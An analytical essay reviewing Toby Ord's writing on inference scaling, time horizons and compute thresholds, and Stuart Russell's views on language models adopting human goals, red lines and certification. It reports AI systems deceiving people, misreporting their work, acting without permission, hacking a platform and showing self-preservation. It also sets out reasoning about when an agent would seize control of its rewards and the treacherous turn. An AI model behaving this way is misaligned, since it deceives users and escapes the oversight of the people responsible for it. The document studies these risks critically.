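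One later result favours the correction. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours by April 2026. With a constant failure rate, it should fail fewer than 1 in 250 of the tasks that take people up to four minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that it failed about 1 in 50, which is the rate a *k* of 0.6 gives for a two-minute task. But METR had only 82 tasks this short, so one or two of them could account for the difference.

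A deeper problem with treating an agent as liable to slip at any moment is that much of what looks like random failure is a difference between tasks it can do and tasks it can't. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every attempt had an even chance of success, six successes in a row would happen once in 64. Ord had allowed for such a split, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling failure rate even if the rate is constant within each task. The split is better for users than random failure, provided they can find out in advance which tasks the agent can do.

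Ord had calculated that AI systems would reach 99 per cent reliability on tasks of any given length about four years after reaching 50 per cent. With a *k* of 0.6, the wait grows to about six years at METR's original rate of progress. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 update, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold, and at that pace the wait is about three years.

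### Extra inference when people use the model

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord examined what would happen to AI policy if developers stopped putting most of their additional computing power into pre-training. The effects depend on whether they use that power in deployment, to run models for customers, or inside the lab, to train better models.

An approximate formula in the essay's appendix shows why deployment is different. Leaving out reinforcement learning, the computing power that a model uses over its lifetime is roughly proportional to

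*ND* + *dNI*,

where *N* is the size of the network, *D* the amount of training text, *d* the number of answers it gives and *I* the length of each answer. Training happens once, but every answer adds to the second term. With Ord's round figures for a GPT-4-sized model (a *D* of 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, and an *I* of 1,000), answering costs more than training after ten billion answers. If each answer becomes a hundred times longer, that happens after a hundred million.

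The same chips can then run fewer copies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that a company could run millions of copies of a new model on the hardware that trained it. If the model needs a hundred times more computing power per task, the company can do only 1 per cent as many tasks on the day of release. Ord counts this as a safety benefit, because the first human-level systems would affect the world less abruptly. They might even cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study them and governments time to see demonstrations of them.

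In December 2025, Ord used a single METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they do. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, but all of them became far more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. It failed roughly half of the two-hour tasks, so a customer who kept retrying would pay about twice the human price on average, and would never succeed on tasks that GPT-5 always fails. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that might be several times too high.

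However, Ord was comparing the newest models at launch, and Epoch AI objected that the price of any given ability falls quickly afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Eight months later GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch estimated that the price generally falls five- to tenfold each year. On that trend, a system that costs a hundred times a human wage at launch would match the wage within two to three years, so Ord's period of grace may be real but is unlikely to last long.

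The supply of inference is also growing. Epoch AI's overview *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to its November 2026 estimate, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, it would offset a hundredfold rise in the computing power each task needs in about three years. Demand may grow faster. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage that raises the price of the best systems and pushes everyday users towards smaller ones, though these should soon match today's best. Ord had predicted this kind of inequality, telling 80,000 Hours that AI was ceasing to be like Coca-Cola, which Andy Warhol admired because the president drinks the same Coke as everybody else.

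High prices do less to limit AI when a problem only has to be solved once. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, raises the case of a single $100,000 query that solves an open research problem. The solution only has to be bought once, so the expense is more like a training cost than a running cost. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was a result of this kind, and a recipe for a weapon would be too.

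Inference scaling changed Ord's view of stolen models. In February 2025 he argued that a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, would become less valuable to steal because a thief would still have to pay for all the inference. For the same reason, open-weight models, which anybody can download, would be less useful and less dangerous. In October the research organisation GovAI published a revised version, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), in which he says only that the value falls "somewhat". He adds that a thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to a few questions, not a mass-market service. Inference scaling increases this risk because it lets weaker models reach the required level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives another reason to doubt the original claim: abilities that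 appear in the best models are likely to be freely available within a year.

Inference scaling is a problem for governments that identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 safety law uses 10²⁶, as did an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. In February Ord suggested as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10²⁷, but would fall below both thresholds. By the same rule, increasing inference about 27 times would lift a model from just under the EU's threshold to the equivalent of 10²⁶.

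A law could also count inference compute, but Ord pointed out that the amount varies from one question to the next, so regulators would have to police how people use a model as well as which models exist. He considered a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, but this would make the threshold less clear, and clarity is its main advantage.

In February Ord thought inference scaling would break the whole strategy of governing AI through training compute thresholds, but by October he wrote that it would "complicate" the strategy. Existing models stop improving after a certain amount of extra inference, and the most capable ones still take a great deal of training. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, fifty times the EU's threshold, so the thresholds still cover the models that governments worry about most. They work less well for models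 trained with less compute. Ord recommends that regulators test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice already calls for developers to take inference into account. The AI Act also lets officials designate a model as risky because of its abilities, but California's law does not.

All of this holds whether or not a model has goals of its own, but it also bears on the takeover that Ord sketched in *The Precipice*, in which an AI spreads across insecure computers. If the AI's intelligence depended on vast amounts of inference, a copy on an ordinary machine would run very slowly, and the AI would need to capture data centres. Ord does not work this out in these essays.

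### Extra inference inside the lab

Developers could instead use the extra inference to train the next model. The simplest way is to have a model produce many proofs, programs and essays, keep the best, and add them to the training text. Ord thinks this would merely revive pre-training, and he is much more concerned about a method that repeats the process.

Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing forerunner of AlphaZero. It began as an untrained network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. DeepMind combined the network with a search program that consulted it thousands of times before each move, and the combined system played better than the network alone. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to suggest, without searching, the moves that the combined system had found by searching. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which supplied better moves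 to learn from. Ord calculates that this happened about 1,160 times in 40 days. By the end, the system had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best humans were rated in the low 3,000s, and the network could play at a professional level without search.

A language model might improve in the same way if its developer trained it to immediately give the answers it had previously reached through long reasoning. The consequences for governments would be nearly the opposite of those from scaling inference in deployment. The new model wouldn't need long reasoning to show its ability, so a company could run many copies from the first day, and the weights would be well worth stealing. Progress might speed up with little outward sign. The inference used in training would count towards the training thresholds, but the EU's duties apply only once a company places the model on the European market.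 Until then, a lab could hold a far stronger system than anyone outside knew about, and officials couldn't tell whether they needed emergency measures. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their best systems can do and what they plan to build next.

Ord said the method might stall on language models, and in October 2025 he counted the fact that no lab had yet made it work as evidence against it. Yet developers do something similar on a small scale when they train cheap models on the reasoning of expensive ones, which Epoch AI gives as one cause of falling prices. This makes Ord's two cases hard to separate. An ability that requires expensive inference this year may be part of a cheap model's weights next year, so a government can't rely for long on the high price of deployment to slow things down.

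Ord's worry about secrecy looks well founded. In November 2026 METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

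### A slowdown that has yet to appear

Ord concluded in October 2025 that reinforcement learning was nearing its practical limit and that companies might be losing the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence. He was more cautious in February 2026, writing in a discussion thread that scaling would become perhaps half as important to progress as it had been since 2020, and that new methods might revive it. He expected an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later.

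So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Globaia reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, and thought there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration. The date Ord gave has not arrived, and he had warned that METR's time horizons might miss the problem, because they measure what an agent can do at almost any cost. The time horizons are also nearing the limit of what METR can measure reliably. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Price trends would test Ord's argument better than rising scores. If the cost of new abilities at launch keeps rising faster than their price falls afterwards, he will have been right about the economics, even if time horizons keep reaching new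 highs.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord treats this uncertainty as a reason to plan for several futures. He argues that governments should prepare for transformative AI within a few years, when they would be least ready for it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk should also start projects that take longer to pay off, and should avoid staking their credibility on an early date. He points out that by 2035 export controls might have helped China build its own chip industry, and today's leading companies might have collapsed. He once thought he had no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. He now puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value.

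## Stuart Russell's account of language models as imitators of human goals

Russell argued in 2023 that training language models on human writing could be dangerous, because a system that learns to imitate people may pick up their goals and pursue them for itself. Ord took comfort from the same training because it teaches the models what people value. Russell made his case in an April talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), and more fully in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July.

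### Imitating writers who have goals

Language models learn to imitate how people choose their words, and people usually choose them for a reason. A politician wants to win office, a journalist wants to keep the reader's attention, and a suitor wants to get married. Russell said on a World Economic Forum podcast that a system with the same goals would be good at producing the same kind of writing, so training it to imitate people could well give it those goals. He called this a "reasonable assumption". In his May 2023 slides, *Safe AI*, he asked whether models do form such goals and gave Microsoft's answer as "We have no idea".

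The training text comes from millions of people with perhaps thousands of different purposes, so the goals a model learns from it need not be consistent. Russell expects the model to learn them as separate modes of writing, just as a model trained on a mixture of English and French keeps the two languages apart. The conversation so far determines which mode is active, so the same model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

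Russell gave no formula for this, but a standard one from probability theory fits his description. If *g* stands for a goal the writer might have, an ideal predictor of the next word *w* would calculate

P(*w* | text so far) = Σ P(*g* | text so far) × P(*w* | *g*, text so far),

adding up over all the possible goals. The first factor is the probability that the writer has the goal, and the second is the probability that a writer with that goal would choose the word. Suppose obsessive suitors wrote 2 per cent of the conversations in the training text, and a gushing line is ten times as common in their conversations as in others. After one such line, the chance that the writer is an obsessive suitor is about 17 per cent. After two it is 67 per cent, and after three it is 95. A chatbot's own replies are part of the text so far, so once it has written a few lines like this it will probably write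 more.

Russell's main example was a February 2023 conversation between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", a pre-release version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. The chatbot told Roose that it loved him and spent pages urging him to leave his wife. When he asked for advice on buying a rake, it gave the advice and then returned to the subject of love. Russell thinks that something in the conversation activated a "marry me" goal and that the chatbot then chose its words to achieve it. Microsoft responded by ending each conversation after five prompts and wiping the chatbot's memory of it.

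Russell told the World Economic Forum that he found this explanation the most natural, though others were possible. One alternative is that the chatbot was merely predicting what an obsessed suitor would write next. Such a system would also ignore Roose's attempts to change the subject to rakes, because obsessed suitors ignore such hints, and it need not want anything from him. Ord similarly interpreted the same chatbot's threats as the simulation of a persona. The supposed goal also disappeared when Microsoft cleared the conversation, whereas the agents in Bostrom's and Russell's books would have tried to stop Microsoft from clearing it. A capable agent looks for new means when the old ones fail, but in the passages Russell quotes the chatbot mostly repeats itself.

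His other examples have similar weaknesses. His slides quote the chatbot's list of destructive acts that might satisfy its "shadow self", including hacking websites and manipulating users, but someone had just asked it for a hypothetical list. He also described how GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out of websites, by hiring a person to solve it and claiming to have a visual impairment. GPT-4 deceived that person to achieve a goal, but people had given it the goal, though the excuse may have come from its training text.

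Some of the harm Russell feared doesn't depend on whether a chatbot wants to persuade people or only imitates persuasive writers. He told the senators that if hundreds of millions of people used chatbots every day, goals of persuasion could have a large and unpredictable effect on public opinion, for instance by gradually increasing hostility towards China. Opinion could also polarise if different users activated opposite goals.

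### Why a robot should not want coffee

In his April talk, Russell considered whether developers were solving the alignment problem by accident, by building models that acquire human goals. He said that it depended on the goals. Some are common goals, such as painting a wall or mitigating climate change, and people who share them are happy whoever achieves them. Others are indexical goals, which refer to whoever holds them, as the word "I" refers to whoever says it. When Russell wants coffee, he wants to drink it himself. A helpful robot would make him a cup, but a robot that had copied his goal would want to drink the coffee. It would be far worse for a machine to copy a person's goal of ruling the universe. Because people have many indexical goals, Russell concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment".

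Both robots learn from the same behaviour, but the helpful one uses it as evidence of what Stuart prefers, as Russell had proposed in *Human Compatible*, while the other copies it. The book's machines would predict what each person prefers, whereas a language model predicts what a person would write and then writes it.

In his May slides, Russell described pursuing even common goals as "also potentially very bad". He gave no reason there, but his book suggests one. People who want to stop climate change also want food and warmth, among other things. A machine that had learned only the climate goal might achieve it by shutting down farming. In his testimony, Russell proposed a simpler rule, that a language model may pursue human-like goals on behalf of people but not on its own behalf.

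Russell, like Ord, thinks human writing contains information about what people value. He said in the April talk that the written record is largely about people doing things and other people being upset about it, and that all of this helps to show what people prefer. But Ord worries that a model will know what people value and not care, while Russell worries that it will want for itself what people want for themselves, including money and power. Ord's claim has better support, because a model can hardly predict human writing so well without knowing a lot about the writers' goals. Russell's claim also requires the model to adopt the goals it learns about, which people do not always do. For example, a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

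There is also a good objection to his conclusion. Human writing includes the words of nurses, teachers and butlers, whose work is to serve other people's goals, and a model that imitated a good butler would bring Russell his coffee. Developers try to achieve something like this when they train a model to imitate a helpful assistant. So imitation could produce the right kind of goal if developers chose the right people to imitate. Russell's best reply is that the assistant is only one of the characters a model has learned, and later training may leave the others in place, as the case of Sydney, which was supposed to be a search assistant, suggests. Russell told the World Economic Forum that OpenAI had boasted of a model that misbehaved 29 per cent less often than its predecessor, which still left most of the misbehaviour.

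### An objective that nobody chose

In *Human Compatible*, the danger comes from objectives that people specify badly. Russell often illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for. Russell told senators that language models were worse, because nobody knows what their objectives are.

Developers give a language model the objective of predicting the next word. Russell worries that the model may come to pursue other objectives because they help it to predict. The standard model of AI does not account for this possibility. In his testimony, Russell first says that under the standard model the objectives machines pursue are "of course, provided by us", and a few pages later warns that language models may be forming their own.

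Russell's account of imitation adds a second way for a machine to end up with a bad objective and leaves the rest of his argument unchanged. He argues that a sufficiently capable machine has reason to resist interference, acquire resources and deceive people about its plans, whether its goal came from a careless programmer or from the human writing it was trained on.

The remedy is harder to apply, however. Russell's off-switch proof covers only machines that are uncertain about human preferences, and in 2023 nobody could look inside a language model and tell whether it had that uncertainty. He told the senators he saw no obvious way to fix the problems of imitation without abandoning language models in their present form as a route to general-purpose AI. He did not expect companies to do that while investing billions of dollars a month. He told CNN that researchers would have to develop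 AI "all over again" on a different foundation, and cited estimates that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it.

The machine in the amended argument is also less single-minded. Someone who wants coffee usually stops after a cup or two, and most human goals have to compete with others. A model with thousands of inconsistent goals, each active for part of a conversation, would find it harder to carry out a long plan than Bostrom's machine, whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. But the amended argument also includes a more direct route to disaster. In Bostrom's theory, agents seek power because it helps them achieve other goals. Many people also want power for its own sake, so a model that learned its goals from them might too.

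Russell may have discussed this in the afterword to the September 2023 reissue of *Human Compatible*, but the afterword is not freely available. Penguin's free sample of the book leaves it out, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced it without describing its contents. Russell's testimony, from two months earlier, is the best public evidence of what he thought at the time.

### Goals from text and goals from reward

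Developers have used more reinforcement learning to train language models since 2023, which has made Russell's argument harder to test. When a model behaves badly, it may be imitating people, or it may have learned that the behaviour earns rewards.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows the difficulty. Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the company abandoned the model in September 2026 because it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Russell responded, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

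Human employees also overstate what they have done and fail to ask permission, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have learned to do the same from human writing. Reward during training seems a likelier explanation. The model was also less lazy than earlier ones, and rewarding finished work could make a model less likely to give up, but also less likely to stop and ask. If Astra learned from much the same text as its predecessor, the text would not explain why it behaved worse. But nobody outside OpenAI can check this without knowing how the company trained the two models.

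Russell has also pointed to signs of self-preservation. *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a December 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, lists among its topics why current AI systems "already lie and self-preserve". Both of his theories predict this. A model that imitates human writing may pick up people's wish not to die, and a robot told to fetch coffee has to stay switched on to do it. Threatening a model with shutdown after it has finished its task could distinguish the two explanations. An agent that values survival only as a means to complete the task would have no reason to object, but an imitator of people might.

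Researchers could also test a model after the first stage of training, before it has received any rewards. But at that point it will continue almost any kind of text, so its apparent goals depend heavily on the text researchers give it. In 2023 Russell told the senators that there was no way to find out what a model's objectives were. Readable reasoning, which showed Ord what o3 was trying to do, has since made this partly possible, but it shows a model's goals more clearly than where in training the model learned them.

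By 2026 Russell was putting more weight on reward. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels summarised Nils Gilman's podcast interview with Russell soon after an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In this account, "verified rewards", given for results that a computer can check, drive reasoning models to pursue an objective by any means necessary. Gardels doesn't mention imitation. In October 2026 Russell was again explaining the danger through the standard model and King Midas, according to *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. He said that fixed objectives had worked well in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than roll to the lift and greet a visitor, but became dangerous once machines could do much more in the outside world.

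So the diagnosis from *Human Compatible* is again Russell's main argument. It fits today's models better than it fit ChatGPT in 2022, because developers now reward models directly for achieving results. Human goals learned from text could still influence how a model pursues those results, but neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor the attack on Hugging Face shows that they do.

### Russell's doubts about what language models can do

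Russell worried about the goals of language models but doubted that the models were very intelligent. In his Senate testimony he suggested that ChatGPT might not be answering questions "in the usual sense", because it did not seem to consult a coherent model of the world. It invented references, and a colleague had seen it write that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger than the other. He acknowledged to the senators that this evidence was anecdotal. Russell told CNN that ChatGPT might play chess sensibly until about move 18, then make a senseless move once the position no longer resembled any in its training text.

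These failures showed that ChatGPT was unreliable, but were weaker evidence that it had no model of the world. The first stage of training rewards plausible text, so even a system with an accurate model of the world might write plausible falsehoods. Doubting that the chatbot had such a model also does not fit well with Russell's account of Sydney. To choose words that would persuade Roose to leave his wife, Sydney would have needed some model of how marriages work and how people react to what they read. That model could have been patchy, adequate for romantic conversation but not for chess. Russell told the World Economic Forum that he was not too concerned about GPT-4 itself going rogue.

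Russell's more precise argument about planning was that a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing each word, so it can't do more computation before that word when the question is harder. This may help explain why, as he told the senators, models that had seen millions of sums still could not reliably add long numbers. To add 478 and 256, a person starts on the right, carries 1 to the tens and then 1 to the hundreds, and gets 734. A model that answers immediately has to write the 7 first, although it depends on both carries. If the model writes out its working, each step becomes part of the input for the next, so it can do as much computation as the problem needs.

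Reasoning models do this, so the limit turned out to apply to immediate answers and not to language models in general. Russell had also said that models had no memory beyond the text in front of them and struggled with complex plans. It is hard to see how a system could complete tasks that take people 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 does about half the time, or disprove the Erdős conjecture, without keeping track of a complicated situation. Still, Russell had warned the senators against complacency, because many groups were already trying to overcome the weaknesses he listed.

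One of his reasons for caution has held up better. His research group had shown that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using an unusual but legal style of play. Russell's slides show a game in which a person rated about 2,300 beat a program rated about 5,200, even though the program had a nine-stone head start. Under the rating formula used in chess, the weaker player would win about one such game in 18 million without the handicap. The program played superbly in familiar positions but had a gap in its understanding that its rating did not reveal. A language model that scores highly on mathematics or programming tests could have similar gaps.

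Russell's forecasts about scaling have been less accurate. He told the senators that more data and computing power were unlikely by themselves to produce AI that matches people in every respect, partly because developers were running out of good text. He saw no way for language models to match an achievement like LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves after hundreds of years of advances in physics. In December 2025, in Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he said that chatbots might have reached "pretty much the plateau". He had been marking students' papers the evening before, and called a couple that he thought were written by AI "word salad". This is poor evidence of a plateau, because he would have been less likely to notice if AI had written the good papers.

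Russell offered the plateau as a reason to doubt that chatbots would lead to human-level AI. He may have been right if he meant only that training on more human text was bringing smaller gains, and Ord thought much the same about GPT-4.5. But when Russell made this argument, the leading chatbots had been learning for about a year from problems with checkable answers as well as from text, and their abilities went on growing quickly in 2026.

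The following month, he gave reasoning models more credit, telling the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that they were closer to human-level AI than pure language models but probably not close enough. He described them as language models combined with classical algorithms that systematically search possible steps of thought. This describes AlphaGo better than o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out its own reasoning, though it would match his 2022 prediction that the field would return to older methods. He gave a 25 per cent chance that the missing breakthroughs would arrive before the investment bubble burst. If they did, he thought the outcome would be in a way worse than a crash, because nobody would know how to control the result.

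In his podcast interview with Gilman later in 2026, Russell said that reasoning models "in principle, have no formal limits". Gardels reports that, in Russell's view, AI has crossed the threshold at which a system can achieve its objectives whether or not people share them. Russell is more cautious in the words Gardels quotes. He describes a point "before that loss-of-control transition" when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the control problem. He says that most of the people he talks to think this point has passed.

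This is a large change from talk of a plateau, but Russell had never treated his doubts about language models as a reason to relax. He reminded senators that in a September 1933 speech the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech the next morning and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

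## Stuart Russell on alignment, certification and red lines

Russell's remedy in *Human Compatible* was mainly a research programme to build machines that are unsure what people want. By 2023 companies were selling language models built differently, and he knew of no technical fix for them. He therefore asked governments to require developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. This requirement would apply whether a system gets its goals from human text, rewards or a programmer.

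### What he asked the Senate for

Governments already regulate nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches, Russell told the Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Food safety experts had assured him that there were far more rules about sandwiches than about AI. In each case the seller must show that the product meets set safety criteria. He wanted Congress to apply the same principle to AI, and his proposals included:

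- licences for AI providers, and a register of hardware, software and possibly large training runs
- removal from the market of any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers, defames real people or helps users make biological or chemical weapons
- a duty on providers to build in a reliable way of shutting down a system and all its copies, and to use it if, for instance, the system starts to replicate
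- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, labels for machine-made content, and access for researchers to systems that might manipulate the public
- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people
- a federal agency that can write rules faster than Congress, an international coordinating body and more public money for safety research

Russell didn't think licensing had to be onerous. About 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year, even though each needs about ten permits. That September he complained that the technology industry had held up regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens", according to Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*.

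In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), written for Senator Chuck Schumer's AI forum in December, Russell focused on the principle that developers must demonstrate safety to regulators before release. Since "safe" was too vague a requirement, he suggested starting with red lines, which are behaviours that a developer must show its system will not exhibit. His examples were copying itself or breaking into other computers, revealing classified information that matters to national security, and defaming real people. A regulator can enforce such a list without a full account of what people value, which Russell thinks nobody can write.

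Some of these red lines are more practical than others. Breaking into other computers is fairly easy to define, and the OpenAI model that later hacked into Hugging Face plainly did it. But a developer can hardly prove that a model won't reveal classified information without knowing what is classified. A strict rule against defamation would have taken ChatGPT off the market, and probably its competitors too, because ChatGPT had already invented a sexual harassment case against a law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Russell accepted that some products might fail, telling the senators "so be it" if a provider cannot show that its system meets the criteria.

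He also told them that these requirements were necessary for safety but not sufficient. *Human Compatible* gives a reason, which Russell calls the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to do something, people will generally fail to write prohibitions that prevent it. For example, a machine forbidden to copy itself could pay somebody to build another like it. Russell expected red lines to have the useful side effect of making companies do more research on making their systems predictable before they could sell them. He still hoped that researchers would eventually develop provably safe AI, which governments could then make compulsory.

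### Agents that no test can clear

In July 2023 Russell told the senators that nobody could say which systems would lead to an existential risk if companies developed them further. Nine months later Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell identified one such group, sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These systems are designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), published in Science, argued that governments should forbid developers to build them. Its main concern was agents that learn by reinforcement learning and plan much better than people do.

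People can withhold such an agent's reward, so it may get more reward by taking control away from them. Whether it would depends partly on how far ahead it plans. In an example with invented numbers, an agent earns one unit of reward a day and expects people to replace it after 30 days. It could instead try to seize control of its rewards, with a 50 per cent chance of success and nothing if it fails. An agent that plans ten days ahead expects 10 units from cooperating and 5 from the attempt, so it cooperates. An agent that plans 1,000 days ahead expects 30 units from cooperating and 500 from the attempt, so it tries to seize control.

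Cohen and his co-authors thought that testing was unlikely to reveal this danger. If a test gives a capable agent a real chance to escape control, the test itself is dangerous. If it doesn't, the agent's good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, used here as an argument for a law. They also concluded that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build such agents. Unlike red lines, which every developer has a chance to pass, this proposal rules out a whole group of systems until someone can show that they are safe.

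The article puts the agent from *Human Compatible* back at the centre of Russell's argument, because the incentive to disable human control is the same one the coffee-fetching robot has. It is also in tension with what he had told the Senate about language models. If a model can pick up goals by imitating people, it might start to make long-term plans without being designed to, and a ban on systems designed to plan could miss it. The ban comes closer to covering the reasoning models that companies have built since, because their training rewards them for completing long tasks. But the reward usually depends only on the current task, so it is unclear whether these models plan far enough ahead for the ban to cover them.

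### Why he regrets the word "alignment"

The week after OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell told The Information that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. According to InternetUA's fuller account of the interview, he said people had come to believe that the only solution was to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what they want. He called this goal unattainable. He also thought it was a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving a system to run by itself.

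Russell had never proposed that machines should know exactly what people want, so this is less of a retraction than it sounds. *AI and Uncertainty* traces his approach to a winter evening in 2014 on the Paris Metro, when it struck him that designers should build systems that work with people on their complex and shifting goals, rather than give a machine an objective and step back. He later wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines must respond to human values "whatever they are".

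The off-switch game shows why Russell wants machines to stay uncertain. Once Robbie is sure that the expensive hotel room is worth +10 to Harriet, it gains nothing by asking her, so if asking takes any effort, it will book without asking. This does no harm if Robbie is right, but if the room is worth −40 to Harriet, she has lost the chance to stop the booking. The danger is therefore a machine that is wrongly confident that it is perfectly aligned.

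Russell's October remarks therefore changed his vocabulary more than his position. In an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR the following month, he again proposed AI that remains uncertain about its goals, according to the summary in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He added that when such a system lacks information, it should put humanity's interests above those of the individual user. He was worried that companies train chatbots to please their users, which can lead the chatbots to give false answers that users want to hear.

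Russell's policy proposals have changed more than his theory. In *Human Compatible*, uncertainty about human preferences makes a machine safe. None of his red lines requires this uncertainty, so a developer using a different design could obtain a certificate if it had good enough evidence that its system would not cross the red lines.

### Certification or a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He promised that "Progress will still seem fast" and compared the plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows drivers without stopping the race. He wanted independent safety evaluators inside the companies, common standards for leading companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement.

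Russell replied in The Guardian that this got the order wrong. InternetUA reports his argument that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown provides. An aircraft maker may put a new plane into service only after it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new plane every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. He found some common ground with Amodei, who also wrote that models above a certain level of ability should need certificates showing that they meet safety criteria.

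Russell supported a pause in 2023, and told the World Economic Forum that year that the open letter calling for one was meant to let regulation catch up with the technology. His later criticism of a slowdown is consistent with this, because in both cases he wanted rules that a system must satisfy, however long that takes. Certification could easily delay AI for longer than Amodei's plan would. Russell also signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which would permit its development only with public support and scientific agreement that it is safe.

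According to InternetUA, Russell thinks the chance of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about 1 in 100 million a year, whereas he says some AI executives put the risk at 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. If losing control killed everyone, a risk of 1 in 100 million a year would amount to about 80 expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. Over a century, the risk would add up to about 1 in a million, which is 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for AI.

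Russell has also changed his mind about when developers should have to show that a system is safe. In 2023 he wanted them to do so before they deployed or sold it. In June 2026, according to the news site AInauten, he asked for licensing and minimum safety standards before companies build advanced systems as well as before they release them. His main concern was AI that finds ways to improve itself, which might escape control while still in the laboratory. The comparison with aircraft works less well here, because a prototype plane endangers its crew and perhaps some people on the ground, while testing a sufficiently capable agent could endanger everyone if Cohen and his co-authors are right.

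Russell believes many AI executives would welcome being forced to stop. He told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that most would like to stop but say so only in private. One told him the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it would make governments regulate. By 1 December Amodei had proposed legislation for his slowdown, though Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts thought it would still allow dangerous progress.

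### Open-weight models and locked chips

Certification is hardest to enforce for open-weight models, because users can change them after download. Russell told ERR that within a year these models could become powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons.

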